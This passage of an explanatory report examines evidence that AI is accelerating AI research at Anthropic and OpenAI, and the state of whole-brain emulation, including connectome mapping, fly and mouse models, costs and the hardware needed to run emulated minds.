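Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

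The 1.9 figure comes from benchmark scores, and METR described how it changes under other assumptions. METR's overall judgement of "about twice as fast" also draws on evidence that isn't public. The 80% figure is the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the argument. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to conclude. But if it had been published, other researchers could have proposed interpretations that METR had missed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

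METR also disclosed limits on its independence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

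An earlier document shows how much the private details can matter. In its August 2026 risk report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup by a factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. "Roughly two" would have described that figure better than "less than two".

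The difference matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

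That reading is reasonable, but METR compared current progress with the rate over a particular period, which may have included Anthropic's slow stretch. A comparison with the fastest earlier rate could give a lower figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

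### Why more code does not mean equally fast progress

Companies can count code more easily than they can measure research progress. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI's part in its own development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products in May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure for the share of OpenAI's code written by AI, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

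Several steps separate eight times as much code from faster AI progress, and the gain can shrink at each one.

The additional code may be less useful. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June report, warns that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code. An AI system might write fifty lines where a person would have written twenty. METR also found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by counting only code that it merged, but merged code can still be unnecessary or hard to maintain.

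Useful code also has to become a finished product. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Releases may have become larger, so the count could miss some of the benefit. But people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and make sure they work together, and writing code faster does little to speed up that work.

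Extra output may also be work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Anthropic shipped more than 800 fixes to the interface that other companies' software uses to access its models. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the fixes cut errors a thousandfold, and engineers estimated that people working without AI would have needed four years. The improvement is real, but Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of human work on it, so AI did not save the company that much time.

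### From code to a faster researcher

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. In a simple economic model, if coding used to take a share s of the working day, eight times as much code multiplies total output by 8^s. Output doubles if that share was one-third and rises by about half if it was one-fifth.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate what the eightfold figure implies. All of them gave a speed-up of more than twofold from coding agents alone, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. If each line were half as useful, the simple model's speed-up would fall to about 1.6-fold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no person other than Kwa did.

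In Anthropic's poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one demanding interpretation of such a claim: AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls a speed-up of that size very unlikely. Employees who report four times as much output may mean that they finish four times as many pieces of work, including minor ones.

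By October the self-reported figure had risen. In informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, so a poll is better evidence that staff find AI useful than of the size of the effect.

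### From a faster researcher to better models

Even a true twelvefold speed-up would not make models improve twelve times faster. Cotra explains why by working backwards from METR's doubling.

Models improve because companies find better algorithms and train with more computing power. If both contributed equally to past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to be twice as fast. If algorithms contributed two-thirds of past progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

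Cotra also assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of research labour. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused, Cotra assumes algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour.

The table applies the same assumptions in the other direction, treating better algorithms and more computing power as equally important. It does not account for research becoming harder.

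| How much faster researchers work | How much faster algorithms improve | How much faster models improve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Individual researchers can therefore speed up greatly while progress on the company's models speeds up much less. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the required speed-up for researchers to about tenfold. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls.

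The match only weakly supports either number. Cotra stresses that the true requirement could be much higher or lower, and small changes to the assumptions have large effects. Ho and Whitfill, for example, estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output at OpenAI. With that weight, a twelvefold speed-up for researchers would make algorithms improve only 2.3 times as fast, and models about 1.6 times as fast.

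### How much of the work people still do

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

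*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how much work agents do, and an agent can spend a whole day on an experiment from which nobody learns anything, so it doesn't mean that each researcher gained the equivalent of three colleagues. The definition of the intern also leaves people to decide which tasks are worth doing, the kind of judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked.

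METR found much the same division of labour at Anthropic. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. Anthropic also said in its June report that its AI could not yet design and train its own successor. So far, this is recursive self-improvement in which people direct the research.

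Whether the faster pace lasts depends partly on how quickly AI's contribution grows. Cotra points out that the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate while the remaining ideas get harder to find. AI would therefore have to keep adding more research labour just to keep progress at twice the old rate.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings in the assessment and one of the hardest to evaluate, because Anthropic redacted the details. It also applies to a company that can keep hiring researchers and buying chips. Self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, would have to continue without growth in staff and chips, and METR's public figures do not separate the effect of that growth from the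 effect of better AI. A company could separate them by holding staff and computing power constant in one area of research for several generations of models and measuring whether progress there still sped up.

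## Brain emulation in the laboratory

AI companies already run a version of the self-improvement loop that the AI route requires, so researchers can try to measure it. They can't study the emulation route this way because nobody has produced a validated emulation of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. The evidence on emulation comes from work on its separate steps and from partial models of small brains.

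The usual starting point is a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which set out what whole-brain emulation would need. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

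A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, could imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a shorter online version by the same team, lists minimum requirements for an emulation. The model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, use an accurate map of their synapses, distinguish cell types, and work on the timescale at which neurons fire. The individual neurons can be very simple. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and could still be a poor match for a real brain.

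### From a living brain to a running model

The work begins by recording neurons in a living animal. Electrodes can detect single spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, but they usually reach a few thousand neurons at most. For calcium imaging, researchers breed animals whose neurons make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the brain through a microscope. This method has recorded about a million neurons in a mouse, but typically at only 1 to 30 images a second, while some neurons can fire more than 200 times a second. Researchers can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off to learn what those neurons cause.

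As in Bostrom's outline, technicians have to slice the brain to map its wiring, which destroys it. Each slice is tens of nanometres thick and is imaged with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons through the images, but it sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, so people have to check its work. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, says that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

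The resulting connectome shows which neurons connect, but electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a cell fires. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer like the one in nappies to swell the tissue to as much as about twenty times its normal size. Researchers can then see synapses with ordinary light microscopes and use coloured labels to identify particular proteins.

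Modellers next write an equation for each neuron. In a popular simple model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the neuron adds up its inputs, the total gradually decays, and the neuron fires if the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and track the flow of ions. Even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable values, which modellers tune until the output resembles the recordings. Different sets of values can fit the same recordings equally well, so experiments that switch neurons on and off are useful for telling them apart.

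Finally, the modellers connect the brain model to a simulated body and test it on recordings and behaviour that they did not use for tuning.

Recording is much harder to scale up than mapping. Microscopes can image dead tissue over years, but a living brain is opaque and easily damaged. Filming a million neurons 20 times a second produces 20 million measurements a second. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would produce 14 billion in a mouse and about 17 trillion in a human. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose using small animals to learn how a neuron's behaviour follows from its structure and molecules, then applying those rules to larger brains. A human emulation would depend heavily on this inference, and nobody yet knows how well it would work.

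| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, in several animals | about half of the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 to 140,000 | whole brain, with corrections still under way | most of the brain, at about one image a second |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | brain and nerve cord, in both sexes | parts of the brain |
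| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | up to a million neurons, just over 1% |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | tiny samples in patients |

### The worm

The first connectome, published in 1986, took 15 years of largely manual tracing. It was a composite of several worms, on the assumption that all worms have nearly the same wiring. Although the composite was a good guide to the species, later maps showed that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

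The wiring diagram also leaves out some communication between neurons. In 2023, Randi and colleagues switched on individual neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often spread in ways the connectome did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

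BAAIWorm, from 2024, is the most complete worm model so far. It represents 136 neurons in fine detail and links them to a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it. Its makers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. BAAIWorm shows that detailed neurons, a body and an environment can work together in one loop. But it covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only one kind of behaviour, and it has no connection to any individual worm's history.

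Sceptics often ask why there is still no worm emulation four decades after the first connectome. Schons answers that researchers lacked data about the worm's neurons, since computers from the 1980s could already run a couple of thousand simple digital neurons. A crawling worm is hard to record because it swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second and twists its body into loops, so tracking software loses the cells. This explains much of the delay. A human brain holds still, but recording it would also be difficult because it has nearly 300 million times as many neurons, most of them too deep for a microscope to reach.

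### The zebrafish larva

In 1979, Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote that it was "no use asking for the impossible", such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. Chen (2026) quotes the remark in *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain*, which describes an experiment that comes close to obtaining both for a whole, though very small, brain.

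A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus filmed more than 70,000 neurons in the brain of a single zebrafish larva for about two hours as it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. The team then sliced and imaged the same brain. Researchers can now look up both the connections and the activity of most of its neurons. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* calls the result the first whole-brain connectome of a vertebrate, although proofreaders are still correcting it, a job of about 35 person-years. A separate dataset from another larva, described in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025), adds some of the missing chemistry by labelling over 40,000 neurons as excitatory or inhibitory.

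A zebrafish model offers good evidence that wiring can predict function. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in a part of the brainstem that helps a fish hold its eyes steady, and built a very simple model from their connections. Although the wiring came from one fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons responded to eye position in 20 others. This result is less helpful for copying an individual, because the model captures what the fish have in common, and a copy would also need what is particular to one fish.

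Another group trained a neural network to predict the filmed larva's brain activity from its earlier activity. Pre-training the network on recordings from two other fish did not improve its predictions. Differences between individual fish might be the reason, but this was a single attempt with a new method, and better techniques may succeed.

### The fruit fly

Fly researchers have the best brain maps. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the connectome of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. In September 2026, a larger consortium published a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and 44 person-years of human labour. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls the new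 connectome the largest brain map to date. Because the neck is intact, researchers can trace pathways from the eyes to the legs.

These maps are "complete" in their neurons but not in all their connections. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, presents a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord that 155 proofreaders corrected over three and a half years. Only 18% of the map's synapses have an identified cell on both sides. The comparable figure for the male map is 40.1%, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an investor's blog. Most of the gaps in the female map are on the receiving side of the synapse, where branches are often too thin to trace easily. The connections between types of neuron still agree well from one fly to another. The maps are therefore good enough to study how a typical fly's circuits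 work, but too incomplete to copy one fly exactly.

Genetically identical flies can have different habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left or right. Researchers could test whether a model had copied an individual by scanning several left-turning and right-turning flies and checking whether each model turned the same way as the fly it was based on.

In 2024, Shiu and colleagues turned the female fly connectome into a working model of about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and used software to infer from the images whether each neuron excited or inhibited its targets. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Many of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments on real flies,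 which is impressive for such crude neurons. But most of the simulated neurons stayed silent, and the model was not tested on flight, courtship or learning.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself, and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* described the fly as a complete brain emulation in a simulated body, and Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

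Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains what the company built. It joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing physical simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints, in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Activity spreads through the brain model.
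3. The software reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord.
4. Controllers in the body turn those commands into movement, which changes what the fly senses.

Most of the visible skill comes from the controllers. Other software had already trained them to walk like a fly, so the brain model only has to send something like "forward" or "left". A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon used only a few and set by hand how strongly each one affected the body. The video also showed activity from a separate model of the fly's visual system, which Eon calls "somewhat decorative" because it hardly influenced behaviour.

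Neuroscientists objected strongly to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published about two weeks after the video, argues that a three-line script would produce much the same footage by telling the fly to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the model's body is so capable that it could make even random signals look like fly behaviour, so a proper test has to compare activity inside the model with activity in a living fly. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

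Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. That is reasonable in principle, but as the critics point out, Shiu's 2024 model would then already be a partial upload. Eon was much more careful in its technical account than in its announcement. In the account, it discloses nearly all of these limits and says the work does not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's full behaviour.

The demonstration shows that a connectome-based brain model can run in a loop with a body, but not that the connectome was responsible for the behaviour. Eon could test this by scrambling the connections between the sensory and descending neurons and running the same scene again. If the virtual fly still fed and groomed at the right moments, its behaviour would not have depended on the real wiring. Eon also did not check whether its fly shared any habits with the fly whose brain was mapped.

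Another approach relies more on the connectome. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the whole wiring diagram as the structure of an artificial neural network, then trains it to move a simulated body. But training can make many structures work, so even if the simulated body walked well, that would not by itself show that the trained network operates as a fly's brain does.

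It is still unclear how much detail an emulation can leave out. In the discussion beneath *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one participant argued that artificial neural networks tolerate a lot of damage and noise, and that brains, which evolved in noisier conditions, should tolerate crude digital neurons at least as well. Another replied that this holds for small random errors, which tend to cancel out, but that leaving out a whole chemical signalling system would push every affected neuron in the same direction, much as a tiny dose of LSD transforms a person's experience. The second argument is more worrying for current models, because most of them leave out this kind of signalling.

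### Mouse and human brains

Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, after recording activity in the same tissue. Proofreaders have corrected the map for only a small fraction of the cells. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that there were models of particular mouse brain regions, including one of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

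A much larger model ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, in 2025. According to the Allen Institute, which built it with Japanese partners, the simulation covers the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The program calculates the voltage in many compartments along each neuron's branches.

Nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex, so the team had to construct the simulation's wiring from databases of cell types and of connections between regions. The result resembles a typical cortex rather than any particular animal's, which makes the institute's description of it as a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex" misleading. The simulation also leaves out the rest of the brain, which contains most of a mouse's neurons. The project's achievement is in computing, because it shows that software can handle detailed neurons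 on this scale. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, called it "only the first step".

There is even less evidence for human brains. The largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex with about 16,000 neurons, of which proofreaders had finished 104 by the time of the 2025 report. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

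The Fudan model used one person's MRI scan, which shows large bundles of fibres but not individual synapses. Two people with similar bundles would yield similar models even if they had no memories in common, so the model is not a first attempt at copying a particular person.

### What the maps cost

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish work costs roughly $100 per neuron. That is a 165-fold fall, but the total cost has risen because the brains are larger. At those prices, mapping the worm cost about $5 million, and mapping a zebrafish larva with 100,000 neurons costs about $10 million. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

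Schons calculates that a billion-dollar budget would require a cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. Proofreading the map is the main obstacle. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the map another $7–21 billion.

Software has since improved that outlook. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, uses a neural network trained on the shapes of real neurons to reject implausible joins, and Schons says it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would reduce the proofreading cost in the Wellcome figures to roughly $90–260 million. E11 Bio, a non-profit, is trying to make neurons easier to trace by giving each one its own combination of coloured protein labels.

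If proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Multiplying by 1,000 to scale up to a human brain gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one. These are rough figures from one expert. Schons's optimistic budget for a complete human emulation is tens of billions, less than the estimate for the first map alone, so Schons must be assuming that equipment will become much cheaper.

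The connectome prices cover only the wiring. Recording activity in the same animal costs extra, and the zebrafish project that combines the two has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

### Models that cannot learn

A brain's synapses keep changing. Some changes fade within seconds and others last for hours or longer. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and remove old ones. Most brain models keep synapse strengths fixed. Eon acknowledges that plasticity, the capacity for such changes, is largely missing from its fly, so the fly cannot learn from experience.

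A frozen emulation of a person might still answer a question, because neurons can hold information briefly by staying active. It could not form a lasting memory of the conversation. It also could not learn new skills, which patients with severe amnesia can usually still do.

This would be a serious problem for the emulation route to superintelligence. Bostrom's example of a thousand years of intellectual work in a day depends on a mind that can build on its earlier discoveries. A frozen emulation would forget its discoveries even if it ran a million times faster.

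The rules by which synapses change over the long term are poorly known, partly because the microscopes that show synapses most clearly destroy the tissue, so they cannot show the same synapse before and after an animal learns something. Experimenters can stimulate living neurons and measure the effect on a few synapses. In one well-known pattern, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. Rules like this describe laboratory experiments reasonably well, but it is unclear how well they describe months of ordinary brain activity.

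Lasting change also involves chemistry that the models leave out. Zebrafish larvae gradually stop reacting to a startling but harmless stimulus when it is repeated, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the long-term form of this learning requires the fish to make new proteins. A model made only of connection strengths and firing thresholds does not include this process. The team also found no substantial datasets on plasticity in zebrafish larvae.

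Errors in a learning rule can build up, unlike errors in a single response. Suppose a faulty rule strengthens a synapse by an extra 1% each day and nothing corrects it. After a year the synapse would be almost 38 times its correct strength. Real brains have ways of keeping their activity stable, but an emulation would have to reproduce those too. A perfect scan combined with slightly wrong rules could therefore produce a mind that began as a good copy and slowly became a different person, or stopped working.

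The same rules may apply, with small variations, in every human brain. If so, scientists would have to discover them only once, while each person's memories would need a separate scan. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. But a generic emulation would depend on learning even more than a personal copy would. A person's knowledge probably depends on the detailed pattern of their synapses, and combining many brains would blur that pattern. Unlike Bostrom's copied engineer, who starts work with decades of training, a generic emulation might need an education before it could work.

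Zebrafish larvae could provide an early test of brain emulation, since they can learn to move their tails in response to a light. Researchers could train some larvae and not others, scan them all, and see whether only the models built from the trained fish's scans responded to the light. That would show whether a scan can capture a memory. Researchers could then train the models of the untrained fish and compare their progress with that of living larvae, which would test the models' learning rules.

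## How fast and how many: estimates for running emulated minds

Suppose researchers solve all of these problems and have a complete, working model of one person's brain. How much it could achieve would then depend heavily on the available hardware. The model might run a million times faster than the original brain or a hundred times slower, and the world's chips might be able to run millions of copies or only a few.

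### The case for very large speed-ups

Brains are slow compared with electronics. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips go through billions of cycles. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second. Signals inside computers typically travel at about 200 million metres per second, roughly 1.7 million times as fast. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom estimated that an artificial neuron would be a million times as fast as a biological one.

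Speed-ups of this size would make possible Bostrom's examples of a thesis written in an afternoon and a thousand years of work done in a day. At ten thousand times normal speed, a four-hour afternoon contains about four and a half years of subjective time. At a million times, an eight-hour working day contains about 900 years. The teacup that takes hours to fall is an exaggeration. In the original passage, which Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, the mind runs ten thousand times faster than normal. A cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter to that mind.

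Signal speed also limits how large the computer can be. A signal moving at 120 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in just over a thousandth of a second. An emulation running a million times faster would have to deliver that signal in just over a billionth of a second. An electronic signal travels 25 centimetres in that time, so the computer could not be much bigger than a brain. For a thousandfold speed-up, it could be 250 metres across. Most fibres inside the brain are slower than 120 metres per second, so the real limits are looser.

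Physics therefore seems to allow enormous speed-ups if the machine is compact enough. But comparing one neuron with one circuit leaves out most of the difficulty. A brain's neurons all work at once, whereas each chip in a large computer must simulate millions of neurons and exchange the results with thousands of other chips.

### What one emulation needs

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain vary enormously because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second.

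As an example, the 2025 team calculated how much computation a moderately detailed model would need. The model divides each neuron into five compartments and lets each synapse grow briefly stronger or weaker with use. It updates all 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses every tenth of a millisecond. Running it at the speed of a living brain would take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. Even this model leaves out long-term learning, most of the brain's chemical signalling, and the glial cells that support neurons.

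The usual unit of comparison is the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Its advertised speed comes from circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and these are poorly suited to simulating the brain's sparse, irregular wiring. The chip's general-purpose circuits do about 67 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic would take about 209,000 chips.

Moving data is a far bigger problem. If the record for each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading every record 10,000 times a second means moving 27 billion billion bytes a second. An H100 can read about three trillion bytes a second, so this would take roughly nine million chips, and most of their arithmetic circuits would sit idle.

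Programmers can avoid most of this traffic. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so nearly all of those updates would record no spike. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the last spike. This could cut the arithmetic for synapses about 800-fold, but the total arithmetic would fall only about 44-fold because the neurons still need constant updating.

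| What the chips have to do | H100s needed, updating every synapse at every step | H100s needed, event-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | about 5,000 |
| Moving data to and from memory | about 9 million | no longer the limit |
| Holding every synapse in memory | 34,000 | 10,000 to 40,000 |

The right-hand column comes from a 2026 estimate, which also stores numbers less precisely to save space and adds the records that long-term learning would require. Its central figure is 20,000 chips for one emulation running at human speed, most of them needed for their memory. The low end of the range assumes programmers could delete most of the weakest synapses without harming the mind, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model.

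Chips with more memory would reduce the number needed. According to Epoch AI, the H200, a later version of the H100, has 76% more memory, which would cut the number from 20,000 to about 11,400. The longer trend is less helpful. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

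Neuromorphic computers, which imitate the brain's layout and compute only when signals arrive, might suit emulation better than conventional computers. One of the largest, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such machines would match the number of neurons in a human brain, but matching the number of synapses would take more than 1,300.

### How many the world could run

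An emulation on 20,000 chips would be expensive. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 AI chips that cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. A tenth of that is $700 million and 30 megawatts, about 1.5 million times the power a human brain uses. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with perhaps $200 for a highly skilled employee.

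One forecast puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If used for nothing else, that computing power could run between 1,000 and 4,000 emulations. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s by Epoch AI's count, enough for between 37 and 147 emulations.

These totals are rough even if the estimate for one emulation is right. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that an "H100-equivalent" measures how many 8-bit operations a chip can do. For emulations, memory matters more. A chip that does twice as much arithmetic as an H100 with the same memory would count as two H100s but hold only as much of a brain as one.

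The number of emulations that could run at once should also grow. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Five more years at that rate would raise the number of possible emulations from 2,000 to nearly 200,000, if memory grew as fast.

Emulations would have to compete with AI for those chips. The 20,000 that one emulation needs could instead run an estimated 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, though future models may need more chips each. Engineers might make emulations run on far fewer chips by replacing parts of the brain model with simpler programs that do the same job. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities was 10^15 operations a second, which about 15 H100s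 could supply. But that estimate is only for performing the brain's tasks. A program that performed them by another method might not preserve a particular person's memories and character, and it would no longer be an emulation in the strict sense.

### Why extra chips do not make a faster mind

Each step of the simulation depends on the one before, so the program must calculate the steps in order. At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) to update their neurons and pass on any spikes in each step. At ten times human speed they have 10 microseconds, and at a hundred times they have 1 microsecond.

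With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs roughly 11 microseconds of arithmetic to update them. A fivefold speed-up allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves about nine microseconds for everything else. A tenfold speed-up isn't possible with this many chips, because it allows only 10 microseconds per step, less than the arithmetic alone takes.

Adding chips helps at first. With 40,000, each chip has half as many neurons and finishes in under six microseconds, so a tenfold speed-up might become possible at twice the price. But messages between chips take as long as before. At a hundredfold speed-up, a step lasts about as long as a message's round trip between two chips, leaving no time for calculation, however many chips there are. The extra chips could run a second emulation but not speed up the first.

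Better software could raise that ceiling about tenfold. Real synapses take up to about a millisecond to pass on a signal, so a program might collect ten steps' worth of spikes and send them together. The new ceiling would still be a thousand times lower than Bostrom's higher figure.

Actual simulations are much slower than the calculated speeds. The Fudan University model took about two minutes on 14,000 chips to simulate one second, even though its neurons were much simpler than the five-compartment kind. The fivefold estimate assumes that event-driven programs will work efficiently across thousands of chips, but published tests of the method cover only networks small enough for one chip.

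A thousandfold or millionfold speed-up may still be possible, but buying more of today's hardware would not produce one. Engineers would need a different kind of machine, with memory beside every processor and very short connections, and nobody has shown how to fit a whole human brain model into such a machine.

### Subjective time and delay

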